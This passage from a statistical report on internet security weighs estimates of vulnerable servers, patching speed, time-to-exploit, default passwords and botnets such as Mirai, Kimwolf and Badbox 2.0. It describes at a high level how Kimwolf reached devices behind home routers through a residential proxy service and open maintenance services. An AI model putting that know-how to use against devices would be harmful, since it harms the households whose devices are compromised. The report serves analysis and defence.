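| Zimbra, worldwide, August 2026 | No fix for one exploited flaw | Not given | Over 12,100 | Unknown | Shadowserver |
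| ColdFusion, worldwide, July 2026 | No fix for one exploited flaw | Not given | Nearly 800 | Unknown | Shadowserver |

Only three of the eight rows have a share (60%, 8% and 23%). Each share measures something different, so their average would not describe any group of servers.

The share of vulnerable servers depends on which flaws and which servers are counted. About 45,000 German Exchange servers were reachable from the internet in 2024, according to BSI (2024). heise online's *BSI warns* reports that, among servers of this kind that year, about 11% ran versions that no longer got updates, 34% of those on supported versions were open to one particular flaw, and only 20% of all the servers had the latest patches. A headline could therefore defensibly give the vulnerable share as 11%, 34% or 80%.

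The unit matters as much as the definition. Klick and colleagues found 1,892 vulnerable services among the 13,497 they identified at German hospitals, which is 14%. They also found at least one vulnerable service at 447 of 1,228 hospitals and operating companies, which is 36%. The second share is higher because one bad service is enough to put a hospital on the list. Their abstract says that 32% of the services were vulnerable, which doesn't match their own counts. (It does match the share of German hospital beds that were in affected hospitals, so the two figures may have been mixed up.)

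A share can also mislead when people repeat it without saying which servers it covers. Rapid7 wrote in 2021 that one in three "impacted" Exchange servers was still open to an attack called ProxyShell. The company had seen 306,552 Exchange servers, of which 222,145 ran an affected version, and 31.7% of those might still have been vulnerable. That is about 70,000 servers, or 23% of all the Exchange servers it saw, so leaving out the word "impacted" overstates the share by more than a third.

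For the chain, f should be the share of reachable machines with at least one flaw that the attacker can use. Adding up the shares for separate flaws usually overstates f, because some servers have more than one. If three flaws each affect 10% of servers, the share with at least one of them could be from 10% to 30%, and is likely to be nearer 10% when the same neglected servers lack all three patches. The share for any single flaw is too low if the attacker has working exploits for several.

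### Why a listed flaw is not an open door

A server can lack a patch and still be hard to break into. Born (2026), in *Fast 22.000 Exchange-Server angreifbar (Sept. 2026)*, explains that to use the August Exchange flaw, an attacker needs an account with basic rights on the server and some action by a user. A stranger who has only found the server in a scan has neither. The Dutch cyber agency later warned, however, that an attacker without an account might be able to run code on the server. In August 2025, nearly 30,000 Exchange servers lacked the fix for another flaw, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nearly 30,000 Microsoft Exchange servers remain unpatched against critical hybrid flaw* (2025). That flaw was useful only to attackers who already had administrator access to the server and wanted to reach the organisation's cloud accounts.

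There are also forecasts of whether attackers will use a flaw. Bitsight's *CVE-2026-62911 Details* gives the August flaw a 1.32% chance of exploitation activity within 30 days, which is higher than for about two-thirds of the flaws in the catalogue. This is the chance that anyone will be seen trying to exploit it anywhere, so it can't be used as the chance that a particular server will be compromised.

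Most listed flaws never appear in a known attack. The security firm VulnCheck keeps its own list of exploited flaws, which is longer than CISA's. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 2026*, reports that VulnCheck added 884 flaws in 2025, while CISA added 245. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck added 495, or 1.4 for every 100 new CVEs, according to its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026).

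The 1.4% is the ratio of the 495 exploited flaws to the new CVEs published in the same six months, but many of the 495 were published in earlier years. Only about 200 of them became known as exploited within a month of publication, which is around 0.6% of the roughly 35,000 new CVEs that the ratio implies. More of the new flaws will become known as exploited later, so "about 1%" is a reasonable round figure for recent flaws. CISA's older figure of less than 4% covers flaws from many years, which attackers have had longer to use.

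The 1% is a share of flaws, not servers, so multiplying f by it would be a serious mistake. Attackers prefer flaws in software that many people run. If they use only one of the 100 flaws in a catalogue, but that flaw is in a program on half of all servers, then 1% of the flaws puts up to 50% of servers at risk. A flaw that attackers use can also affect few servers. A third of the flaws that VulnCheck added in early 2026 were in systems for managing websites, many of them in WordPress plugins, and a plugin may have few users.

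The figure also depends on which flaws attackers have chosen to exploit so far, and which attacks somebody noticed. Writing an exploit takes work, and an attacker with one good exploit may not need another. If AI makes exploits easier to write, the share could rise even if the flaws stay the same. VulnCheck's data don't show that yet. There were 45% more new CVEs than in the previous half-year, but only 10% more newly exploited flaws. Attackers had used 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 flaws that researchers found with the help of AI. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that such flaws are no more dangerous than others, but many of them were only months old, and attackers often start using a flaw long after it is published.

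## Comparing how fast flaws are fixed with how fast they are exploited

The share of vulnerable machines, f, is highest when a maker releases a patch and falls as owners install it. Meanwhile, attackers write an exploit, if they don't already have one. The number of machines the exploit can work on depends on how far f has fallen by the time they use it, so an estimate needs to put patching and exploitation on the same timeline.

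### How to read a survival curve

A survival curve shows the share of vulnerable machines still unpatched after a given number of days. Medical researchers use the same kind of curve to show the share of patients still alive some years after a diagnosis. Unlike an average repair time, the curve includes machines that nobody has fixed. If owners patch half of their machines within a week and never patch the rest, the average repair time is less than a week, but the curve levels out at 50%.

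Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, the American telecoms company's yearly study of break-ins, uses a curve from Qualys, a security company that scans its customers' machines for flaws. Qualys' full analysis, *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026), covers 1.01 billion records from November 2021 to October 2025, all for flaws on CISA's KEV list. Each record, or "instance", is one flaw on one machine, so a laptop with three listed flaws counts three times. Qualys measures time from the day CISA lists the flaw.

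In the table, each year runs from November of the previous year through October. The last column applies the 2025 shares to 10,000 servers that all have the same flaw.

| Days after listing | Still open, 2024 | Still open, 2025 | Left of 10,000 servers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 80.4% | 85.8% | 8,580 |
| 7 | 60.0% | 68.1% | 6,810 |
| 28 | 27.0% | 35.0% | 3,500 |
| 91 | 14.6% | 20.6% | 2,060 |
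| 182 | 9.2% | 13.4% | 1,340 |
| 364 | 5.1% | 9.0% | 900 |

The curve starts below 100% because some owners patch before CISA lists the flaw. After four weeks, 3,500 of the 10,000 servers are still open to attack. After a year, 900 are, and few of those seem likely to be fixed soon, since the number fell by only 70 in the previous 12 weeks. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) puts the number of these long-unfixed instances at roughly 47 million among Qualys' customers. Qualys' explanations include old systems, unclear ownership and rules about when staff may take a machine offline.

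These numbers understate how much a patient attacker gains from servers that are fixed late. Together, the 10,000 servers are open to attack for nearly 700,000 server-days in the first year, and over three-quarters of those come after day 28.

The 9% is less reliable than the 35%. CISA listed some of the 2025 flaws too late for Qualys to follow them for a full year, which Qualys says can make the end of the curve look slightly better than it should. The bias could also go the other way, because Qualys may have counted every unfixed instance as open at day 364, however recently CISA had listed the flaw. That would explain why its count of open instances at day 364 (47.3 million) is so close to its count when observation ended (47.1 million). The main part of the same report also gives a much lower figure for critical KEVs in calendar year 2025, with 12% open at 90 days instead of 21%. That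 gap is larger than the slight shifts Qualys says can come from using different reporting years.

It is also not certain why 2025 was worse than 2024. Qualys attributes this to the larger workload, because the number of instances grew by 78% while completed repairs took about as long as before. But the number had grown by 145% the year before, and the curve still improved at every point in the table, so volume can't be the whole explanation. A different mix of flaws may have contributed. Qualys also sells the automated patching it recommends as the remedy.

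### Whose machines the curve describes

Qualys' data mix laptops with servers, and owners patch laptops much faster. Among 52 flaws Qualys examined separately, the median repair time for those on laptops and other user machines was consistently under 14 days, because most organisations have tools that install those updates automatically. The median was 125 days for a flaw in Oracle's WebLogic, which runs business applications, and 232 days for one in Cisco's network software. Some of the laptop flaws had more than 12 million instances each, so they probably dominate the average curve. The estimate that 3,500 of 10,000 servers would remain unpatched after four weeks is therefore probably too low for servers like those running WebLogic.

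Individual products can be far above or below the average, as the counts for SharePoint and German Exchange servers showed. If someone has counted a particular product, that count is a better guide than the curve.

The customers are also a selected group, because they pay for a scanner and usually have someone to read its results. Owners without these are probably slower to fix flaws, and a machine that its owner has forgotten may never enter the data. Qualys doesn't claim that its sample covers all organisations.

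### Nine days, 43 days and 26%

Three other patching figures from the same year seem to contradict each other. Qualys reports a median of 9 days from detecting a flaw to closing it. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* (2026) quotes Verizon's median of 43 days for a flaw to be "fully patched", up from 32 the year before. It also reports that the more than 13,000 organisations in Verizon's study fully fixed only 26% of their KEVs, down from 38%.

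The figures count different things:

| Figure | What it counts | Clock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median of 9 days | One flaw on one machine, finished repairs only | From the scanner's first detection to the fix |
| 35% open at day 28 | One flaw on one machine, finished or not | From CISA's listing |
| Median of 43 days | One flaw across an organisation, probably finished repairs only | From detection to the fix on the last machine |
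| 26% fully fixed | One flaw across an organisation, finished or not | None |

The 9-day figure excludes machines that still have the flaw. If those machines are included and time is measured from CISA's listing, it takes until the third week for half of the machines to be fixed.

Verizon's wording suggests that its 43-day median measures the time until the last affected machine is patched. The figure must also leave out most cases, because organisations fully patched only 26% of KEVs, and a median that included the rest would have no finite value. The 43 days therefore seem to describe only the quarter or so that were fully patched.

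Verizon's 26% counts only flaws that were fixed on every affected machine, so missing one machine excludes a flaw. Qualys' customers closed 91.1% of instances in 2025. If each affected machine independently had that chance of being fixed, an organisation with 14 of them would have a 27% chance of fixing them all. Real machines aren't independent, since neglected ones tend to have the same owner, but the example shows how a 91% closure rate and a 26% completion rate can both be right. Blizine (2026), a news site, reports the rest of Verizon's breakdown, in which organisations had partly fixed another 58% of the KEVs and hadn't touched 16%.

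Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) leaves out the word "fully" at one point and says that organisations remediate only 26% of KEVs, which a reader could take to mean that 74% of the holes stay open. Tenable, a competitor of Qualys that also gave Verizon data, does report figures of its own in which more than half of the affected machines had not been fixed in nearly all of its product categories. The article doesn't explain how these shares were calculated. Tenable may have averaged over flaws, in which case a rarely used developer tool would carry as much weight as Windows.

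The survival curve is the right choice for estimating f because it counts instances on machines. The 26% is more useful for judging whether an organisation has at least one way in.

Verizon's data end in October 2025, before AI began to add large numbers of newly found flaws to the load.

### What happens after the first year

*How quickly do we patch?* (Kopriva, 2025), a SANS Internet Storm Center diary entry, covers a longer period, using 30 months of daily Shodan counts of addresses vulnerable to flaws on the KEV list. Shodan could detect only 200 to 250 of the roughly 1,380 flaws then listed, and Kopriva excluded those with fewer than 50 vulnerable addresses.

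For most of the remaining flaws, the number of vulnerable systems fell in a roughly straight line and slowly levelled out. Apart from jumps caused by Shodan's own methods, every sharp drop came from the removal of old systems rather than a burst of patching. The clearest case is a set of Exchange flaws from 2021, where the number of vulnerable addresses dropped steeply in late April and early May 2023, just after Microsoft ended support for Exchange 2013.

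Qualys' curve falls steeply in the first month and Kopriva's charts don't, partly because the charts begin in early 2023 and so omit at least the first three years after a flaw published in 2019. They also include owners who have never bought a scanner. Fixes may be faster than the charts suggest, though, because Shodan relies mostly on what a server displays and can miss a backported fix.

Flaws are sometimes patched quickly. Kopriva cites a 2019 Citrix flaw, nicknamed "Shitrix", for which the number of vulnerable systems became almost insignificant, but treats it as an exception.

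### Why the average time-to-exploit is negative

Time-to-exploit is the number of days from the release of a patch to the first known exploitation of the flaw, and it is negative if exploitation comes first. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates that the mean was minus seven days in 2025, based on work by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026).

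A few very early zero-days can make this mean negative on their own, so it doesn't show that attackers have a week's head start on a typical flaw. If attackers exploited nine of ten flaws five days after the patch and the tenth 115 days before it, the mean would be minus seven days, even though owners had five days to patch nine of the flaws. Some real cases are about this extreme. Qualys lists a flaw in the file-compression program WinRAR that attackers used 110 days before its disclosure, and one in Windows that they used 182 days before.

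The mean time to exploit can also hide zero-days. Mandiant's analysis of flaws disclosed in 2023 included 138 that attackers had exploited, and *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024) reports that 97 of them (70%) were zero-days. The slow cases still pulled that year's mean above zero, to plus five days (Help Net Security, *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*).

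*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 100 exploited zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, so the fall from plus five to minus seven does not mean that zero-days became more common.

VulnCheck's figures avoid some of these problems because they include shares and medians. Garrity reports that, of the 884 flaws first seen exploited in 2025, attackers had exploited 29% on or before the day the CVE was published, up from 23.6% in 2024. That is about 256 flaws, or 0.5% of the 48,172 that Qualys counts as disclosed in 2025. Garrity adds that not all the same-day cases are zero-days, since an attack can follow a patch within hours.

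In the first half of 2026 the share fell back to 23.4%. VulnCheck counted about 200 flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication, in line with 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. So by June the jump in new CVEs had not led to more early exploitation. That may have changed since, and the data stop before PHP2Shell.

VulnCheck's median time from publication to evidence of exploitation was 120 days in 2025 and 80 days in the first half of 2026. Mandiant's mean for 2025 was minus seven days. The two companies' figures probably differ so much because they count different flaws. VulnCheck includes any flaw first seen exploited in the period, however old it is, while Mandiant's 2023 analysis covered only flaws disclosed that year. If Mandiant's 2025 analysis did the same, it would leave out a flaw from 2019 that attackers first used in 2025, which VulnCheck would record as a delay of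 about six years. The companies also start counting from different events, VulnCheck from the CVE's publication and Mandiant from the patch's release, and these don't always happen on the same day.

None of these figures measure how many machines were attacked. A zero-day is counted once it has one known victim, and attackers often use zero-days against only a few chosen targets. In 2012, Bilge and Dumitraş studied 18 zero-days using data from 11 million machines and found that the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times after disclosure.

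For the same reason, Qualys' claim that defenders were too slow for 88% of the 52 flaws it studied is weaker than it sounds. It compares the average organisation's repair time with the first attack anywhere in the world. A server patched on day 20 is safe from that flaw if nobody attacked it in the first 19 days.

### How reliable the dates are

Comparing how fast flaws are fixed with how fast they are exploited requires knowing when exploitation began, and usually nobody does. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026), Bonhomme and Dulaunoy of Luxembourg's computer emergency centre collected public, machine-readable dates for 3,758 exploited flaws.

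For 2,401 of the flaws, the earliest evidence of exploitation was the date a catalogue such as CISA's listed them. Only 875 had a first-hand observation of exploitation, nearly always from a honeypot. Many listings also come in batches. CISA listed 287 flaws on the day its catalogue opened, though attackers had been using some of them for years. In all, 1,041 of the exploitation dates fell on days when somebody listed or imported a backlog.

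Patch dates were even scarcer, with dated evidence for 15.7% of the flaws. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy excluded the batch days and the cases in which the patch and the evidence of exploitation fell on the same day in an unknown order, which left 366 flaws. For 307 of them, the patch came before the evidence of exploitation, by a median of 188 days. For the other 59, it came after, by a median of 7.6 days. They report the two groups separately because a mean over both would mix two populations. They also warn that the 7.6 days mostly measure the time from a catalogue listing to a software distributor's fix, which may come later than the software maker's own.

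The study's own corrections show how sensitive these numbers are to errors in the dates. In the first run, 40% of the exploitation dates were actually the dates on which somebody had published exploit code, which doesn't show that anyone used it. Removing them cut the number of flaws "exploited before disclosure" from 458 to 86. It later turned out that one catalogue had filled in missing listing dates with the CVE's publication time. Keeping those entries would have raised the number from 69 to 157.

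Mandiant draws on its own investigations, so it may not have made these particular mistakes. But exploitation can begin before Mandiant or anyone else observes it, so the true mean could be even lower than minus seven days. A change of a few days from one year to the next is therefore weak evidence that exploitation has become faster or slower.

### React2Shell, from disclosure to mass exploitation

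React2Shell is a flaw in React Server Components, software that many websites use to build pages on the server. It lets a stranger run code on that server without logging in. A researcher reported it to Meta, which maintains React, on 29 November 2025, and the patch and the public announcement came out together on 3 December. Within a week, CISA added the flaw to its list of those known to be exploited.

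*Internet-Scale Measurement of React2Shell Exploitation Using an Active Network Telescope* (Singh, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) tracked the exploitation that followed, using a "telescope" of 635 internet addresses with no real machines behind them. The telescope accepts connections and records the first data each visitor sends. Legitimate users have no reason to connect, so any exploit code that arrives almost certainly comes from someone trying large numbers of addresses.

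The first exploit arrived on 5 December, two days after the patch, and only two sources were active that day. Exploit connections to the larger of the telescope's two parts, which has 511 addresses, peaked at 88,197 on 19 December. By the end of the month, these connections had come from 735 source addresses. Half of the sources had tried 32 or fewer of the 511 addresses, and only a few had tried all of them, so most of these scanners were not trying to reach every machine on the internet.

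The two days are an upper limit, because earlier attacks could have missed the telescope. An attacker who tried a million random addresses would have about one chance in seven of reaching it, and an attacker with a list of chosen targets would have almost no chance. Nothing at the telescope could be broken into, and the study didn't measure how many servers were vulnerable or how many break-ins succeeded.

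React2Shell's time-to-exploit was at most two days, and PHP2Shell's was minus four days, counting from the first attempts. The mean of the two is minus one day, even though owners of React servers had a patch before the first recorded attack.

The survival curve gives a rough estimate of how many vulnerable servers the attackers could have found. If 10,000 React servers had been patched at Qualys' average rate for 2025, and CISA had listed the flaw on the day of the patch, about 8,000 would still have been vulnerable when the first exploit reached the telescope, and about 5,000 at the peak of the attacks two weeks later. The true numbers may have been lower because hosting companies added emergency protections.

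The same curve limits how much an attacker can gain from speed. A sweep of all 10,000 servers on day 28 would find 3,500 still open. A sweep on day 7 would find 6,810, and one before any patch existed would find all 10,000. Even a zero-day exploit would therefore reach less than three times as many open servers as an exploit first used on day 28.

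## Judging the security of routers, cameras and other devices

The patching figures from Qualys and Verizon describe organisations, which usually employ someone to install updates. Households don't, although their routers, cameras and televisions are also computers. Owners often leave a device's settings alone once it works.

Barrera, Molloy and Huang (2017), in *IDIoT*, explain what makes these devices useful to attackers. The devices are always on and connected, and they lack the computing power to run antivirus software. Many have no screen, so an owner can't easily tell that something is wrong. Updating the firmware, the software built into a device, tends to be awkward. Many devices also stay in use after their maker stops supporting them, and some after the maker has gone out of business.

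The survival curve for a flaw found in a router past its end of life starts at 100% and falls only as owners throw the routers away. Office equipment can also be slow to get fixed, even when someone is in charge of it, as Qualys' figure for Cisco's network software showed.

The share with an unfixed flaw, f, is also harder to measure for devices, because home routers hide most of them from internet scans. Security software on a home computer can scan the network from inside, but it covers only the homes of people who installed it. Most figures therefore describe one kind of device or one network, and any estimate of the share of outdated or unsupported devices across all homes would be largely a guess.

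### Whether owners can update a device

*Am I Just Dumb?* (Van Harten, Hernández Gañán and colleagues, 2026) looked at owners rather than devices. It asked 28 people in the Netherlands to follow two common pieces of government advice: check for updates and change the default password. Each person tried both on three devices from a set of six bestsellers that included a camera, a printer and a smart speaker.

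In 38 of the 84 attempts to check for updates (45%), participants found the update for the device's firmware. In another 19, they found only an update for the device's phone app, and all 19 times they believed they had followed the advice. In the other 27, they found no update. Several participants didn't know the word "firmware", which the devices used but the advice didn't.

Results varied a lot by product, with 11 of 13 attempts succeeding on the camera and 3 of 13 on the printer. The camera's app helped by using the same wording as the advice and displaying a message when the firmware was current.

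The 45% does not measure the share of devices with current firmware, because some devices update themselves without the owner's help. In six of the attempts, the device either began updating or stated that it did so automatically. For devices that rely on the owner, 45% is probably too optimistic, since most participants were well educated and had used such devices before, and all of them had been asked to try in a laboratory.

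### Default passwords

A default password is one the maker sets at the factory. It is dangerous when every unit has the same password, because anyone can look it up.

Cui and Stolfo, in *A Quantitative Analysis of the Insecurity of Embedded Network Devices*, spent a year scanning large parts of the internet for devices whose most powerful account still had its factory password. In 2010 they reported over 540,000, more than 13% of all the devices they discovered. The devices with factory passwords included office firewalls and household equipment such as adapters for internet telephones. According to Barrera and colleagues, the share was highest among modems and routers that internet providers issued to customers.

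The 540,000 is a minimum for the number worldwide at that time, because the scan didn't cover the whole world. *Reflections on the Engineering and Operation of a Large-Scale Embedded Device Vulnerability Scanner*, a later paper by the same two researchers, reports over 1.1 million "trivially vulnerable" devices. The 13% is 16 years old and covers only devices that responded to the scan. Devices hidden behind home routers could have been more or less secure, so the share among all devices could have been higher or lower.

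Van Harten and colleagues cite a much lower figure, 4.7%, from a 2019 study by Blythe, Sombatruang and Johnson. Blythe and colleagues looked for the manuals and support pages of 270 consumer devices, obtained them for 170, and found a documented default password for eight of those. The figure is a share of products, so a camera that sold a million units counts the same as one that sold a hundred. It also depends on what makers choose to write down, and it doesn't show whether buyers changed the password.

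The 13% is the share of devices in use whose owners had not changed the default password, while the 4.7% is the share of products whose makers mention one, so the difference between them doesn't show a fall. If manuals mention only a third of the default passwords that exist, and half of buyers change theirs, about 7% of devices would still be open. If manuals mention all of them, the share would be about 2.4%. Both assumptions are invented, and the 2019 figure doesn't help to choose between them.

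The devices are better evidence of progress. Van Harten's team searched its six devices and found no password shared between units. The printer had a unique PIN printed inside the ink cartridge door, and the camera's local account was off until the owner set it up. Six products is a small sample, but these were bestsellers. UK rules now require passwords that are unique to the device or chosen by the user, but they apply only to new products, so devices with shared passwords will stay in use for years.

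Shared passwords made the Mirai botnet possible in 2016. Its software tried standard lists of factory passwords on devices reachable from the internet and took over about 150,000 of them, mostly video recorders and surveillance cameras. Its operators used these devices for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines flood a target with traffic until it can't serve anyone else. The attacks took GitHub, Twitter, Reddit and Netflix offline for a time.

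Barrera and colleagues put the peak at 1.5 terabits per second. Divided among 150,000 devices, that is 10 megabits per second each, which many home connections can send. A botnet can therefore disrupt famous websites with a tiny share of the world's devices, so such an attack is poor evidence that the attacker controls a large share.

### How Kimwolf got behind the home router

The Mirai botnet could infect only devices that accepted connections from unknown computers on the internet. In 2025 another botnet, Kimwolf, used residential proxy services to infect devices that didn't.

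A residential proxy service rents out home internet connections. The customer's traffic passes through a device in somebody's home, so the visit appears to come from that household. Some customers use this to collect data from websites that would otherwise block them, and others use it to hide computer break-ins. The device may be a phone with a game or a free app that contains the proxy company's code, often without the owner's meaningful consent.

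Most proxy services try to stop customers from reaching other devices in the home whose connection they rent. Krebs on Security (2026), journalist Brian Krebs's site, describes how Kimwolf's operators got around this block at IPIDEA, a Chinese proxy service then thought to be the world's largest. They could contact the household's other devices through the rented connection, much as if they had joined its wifi.

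Many of those devices were Android TV boxes from little-known brands, sold for $40 to $400 with the promise of free access to paid streaming services. Benjamin Brundage, founder of the security firm Synthient, bought several of the models most common in the botnet. Nearly all had a maintenance service switched on that manufacturers use for testing, and anyone who connected to it got full control of the device without logging in. Kimwolf also infected digital photo frames.

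An example from Krebs on Security shows how little an owner has to do wrong for their devices to be infected. A friend comes to stay and joins the wifi with a phone that contains proxy code. Others can now rent the home's connection, and Kimwolf's operators use it to look for devices with the open maintenance service. They infect the TV box and the photo frame, which stay infected after the friend leaves.

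Synthient's *A Broken System Fueling Botnets* dates the botnet's activity to early August 2025 and estimates that it had over 2 million devices by the start of 2026, with large numbers in Vietnam, Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia. The operators made money by selling DDoS attacks, renting out the devices as proxies, and installing other companies' apps for a fee.

Most accounts of Kimwolf give a figure of two-thirds, but they use it to mean different things. Synthient reports that 67% of the exposed Android devices in IPIDEA's pool required no login. Krebs on Security reports that two-thirds of Kimwolf's infections were TV boxes that required no login. Synthient's figure is more useful because it estimates f for a defined group, the Android devices that IPIDEA's customers could reach. The success rate, e, must also have been high for that group, since Synthient reports that Kimwolf found and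 infected vulnerable devices within minutes of their joining the pool.

### What counts as reachable

An internet scan would have missed most of these boxes because they were behind home routers. Scans alone therefore give too low an estimate of a, the share of machines that are reachable. The estimate should also count devices that share a network with something an attacker can already use.

Multiplying averages can give the wrong correction when the worst devices are also the easiest to reach. Suppose that, of 100 million homes, 2% have a device with proxy code and 2% have a TV box with no login (these figures are invented). If the two were unrelated, 40,000 homes would have both. But Synthient bought some of the commonly infected models and found proxy code already running on them, so the same box can be both the way in and the target. If that were true of every box, 2 million homes would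 have both, fifty times as many.

An attacker who gets behind the router still needs a flaw in each device they want to break into, so a laptop with current updates and no open services would probably have been safe from Kimwolf. Kimwolf's route past the router also depended on how each proxy service filtered its traffic. Brundage warned 11 providers, which were all affected to some degree, but saw Kimwolf use only IPIDEA.

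Offices have the same problem. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that nearly 25% of customers of the security firm Infoblox had at least one device that looked up a Kimwolf-related domain name after 1 October 2025. Infoblox takes this to mean that the device relayed a scan of the local network, but stresses that a scan is not an infection. The 25% is a share of customers rather than devices, so it could be that high even if very few devices were relays. If each customer had 1,000 devices, each with the same independent chance of being a relay, a chance of about one in 3,500 would produce the 25% figure.

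Spur, a company that tracks proxies, found them in nearly 300 government networks, 318 utility companies and 166 hospitals or healthcare companies. Its co-founder Riley Kilmer said some of these devices might be on separate parts of the network, where access to them "doesn't really mean much". The devices are possible starting points for an intruder, but nobody has reported how many let an intruder get further into the network.

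### Two million devices at 12 million addresses

Synthient observed the Kimwolf botnet at around 12 million different internet addresses a week, but estimated that it contained about 2 million devices. Home connections change address, so counting each address as a device would overstate the botnet's size about sixfold.

XLab, a Chinese security firm, estimated a similar size, at least 1.8 million devices. It had seen 2.7 million addresses but warned against treating each one as a separate device. XLab's figures work out to 1.5 addresses per device and Synthient's to six, so there is no standard ratio for converting addresses to devices. The ratio depends on how long the count lasts and how often each internet provider changes its customers' addresses.

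Counts can also be too low. XLab notes that a count at any one time misses some infected TV boxes, because people switch them off at night and the boxes are spread across many time zones. Two infected boxes in one home also share a public address, so a count of addresses treats them as one.

The figure of 2 million has been used for both addresses and devices. According to Krebs on Security, on 30 December 2025 Synthient was tracking roughly 2 million IPIDEA addresses that Kimwolf had exploited in the previous week. Those addresses may represent far fewer than 2 million devices. The total for the whole botnet is more reliable, because XLab's estimate is close to Synthient's.

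### Devices infected before sale

Some devices are compromised before anyone plugs them in. In July 2025 Google sued the unknown operators of Badbox 2.0, which it described as a botnet of over ten million unofficial Android streaming devices used for advertising fraud. The FBI had warned a month earlier that criminals either put malware on the devices before purchase or infected them during set-up, through apps the buyer had to download.

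The five-factor chain doesn't apply to boxes infected before purchase, because attackers don't have to find them or break in. The number compromised is the number sold and still in use. Whoever controls the botnet's central server controls all of these boxes, which makes the server a target for other criminals. In January 2026 Krebs on Security reported that Kimwolf's operators had shared a screenshot indicating they had broken into the control panel of Badbox 2.0. If the screenshot was genuine, that one break-in may have given them access to more devices than Kimwolf had infected itself.

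People don't always agree that such devices are compromised. Krebs on Security's *‘Popa’ Botnet Linked to Publicly-Traded Israeli Firm* (2026) describes Popa, software that makes millions of TV boxes relay strangers' traffic. Researchers at the security firms Synthient and Qurium linked it to NetNut, a proxy service owned by the Israeli company Alarum Technologies. Alarum rejects the word "botnet" and says that its software shares bandwidth without compromising the device. By the definition used here, whether a box is compromised depends on whether its owner agreed to this use. Alarum says it emphasizes notice and consent, but most people who buy these boxes don't know what the software does.

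The table compares the largest recent networks with Ericsson's estimate of 22.3 billion connected devices. The size of Aisuru, a botnet first identified in August 2024, comes from Krebs on Security (2025). NetNut's size comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026).

| Network | Date of estimate | Devices | Share of 22.3 billion |
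| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Badbox 2.0 | July 2025 | Over 10 million | 1 in 2,200 |
| Aisuru | October 2025 | At least 700,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| Kimwolf | January 2026 | Over 2 million | 1 in 11,000 |
| NetNut | July 2026 | At least 2 million | 1 in 11,000 |

The four add up to nearly 15 million, or about one device in 1,500. That total counts some devices more than once, since Google found NetNut components in Badbox 2.0, and Krebs on Security (2026) reports that Kimwolf's operators used Aisuru to start their botnet. (Unit 42 says the same people ran both, while Krebs wrote in January that Aisuru appeared to belong to a different group.) But the total leaves out smaller botnets and any that nobody has found. The infected share of unofficial TV boxes must be far higher than one in 1,500, but it can't be calculated without a count of the boxes in use.

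### What the takedowns of 2026 achieved

On 28 January 2026 Google announced that it had acted to remove the domains of IPIDEA, a residential proxy network. This cut the number of devices available to the operators by "millions", according to Reuters' *Google disrupts large residential proxy network* (2026). Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups* reports that Google had seen over 550 hacking groups use IPIDEA's addresses in a single week that month.

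On 19 March the United States seized domains and servers that controlled the Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad botnets, while Canada and Germany pursued the people who ran them. According to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*, the four botnets comprised over 3 million devices and launched hundreds of thousands of attacks. In May Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man on suspicion of building and operating Kimwolf. Krebs on Security had named him in February. Google took action against NetNut on 2 July.

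Seizing a control server cuts the operator off from the infected devices, which lowers h, the share of successes that give lasting control. It doesn't remove the flaw, and the Justice Department announced no plan to clean or repair the devices. Krebs on Security reported in March that several other botnets had copied Kimwolf's way of spreading and were competing for the same boxes.

Kimwolf had already survived one takedown. Brundage saw it recover from almost nothing to 2 million infected systems in a couple of days, just by using IPIDEA's connections again. If that figure counts addresses, as the 30 December count did, the recovered botnet had fewer than 2 million systems. In February, Unit 42 found a new version with a function that the developers had added in response to the December takedowns. This was before the March operation, so it isn't evidence of whether Kimwolf survived that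 one too.

The proxy companies adapted too. Qurium found that someone registered several dozen new domains to control Popa immediately after the July 2025 action against Badbox 2.0. After the action against IPIDEA, Google Threat Intelligence Group saw operators who had lost devices buy capacity from their competitors and resell it. Reselling keeps customers supplied, and it means that adding up the services' advertised sizes can count the same device several times.

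There is little evidence on whether attacks became rarer. CNews' *Ликвидация ботнетов Aisuru и Kimwolf не позволила улучшить ситуацию с DDoS-атаками* (2026) reports that the March operation did not improve the DDoS situation in Russia, but the claim comes from StormWall, a company that sells DDoS protection.

IPIDEA's fix may have done more to protect the boxes than any seizure of control servers. On 28 December 2025, eleven days after Brundage's warning, IPIDEA blocked its customers from reaching other devices on the home network. That lowered *a* for every box behind an IPIDEA connection without their owners doing anything, but the fix covered only IPIDEA's network. In July 2026 Google warned that NetNut's customers could still reach other devices on a home network, and cited reports that attackers had used NetNut to spread variants of Mirai.

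Only a change to the devices themselves lowers f. Google's Play Protect, a security program built into certified Android devices, disables apps that contain NetNut's code, but the unofficial TV boxes generally aren't certified. Synthient advises owners of an infected box to wipe or destroy it.

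## Working out how often organisations suffer intrusions and ransomware

The counts so far are of machines an attacker might be able to break into. The most useful measure of how often attackers do break in is a yearly rate, which is the number of organisations that had at least one intrusion in twelve months divided by the number that could have had one. Most reports on cybercrime give only the first number, or a share of something else, such as the share of break-ins that involved ransomware.

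### What a representative survey finds

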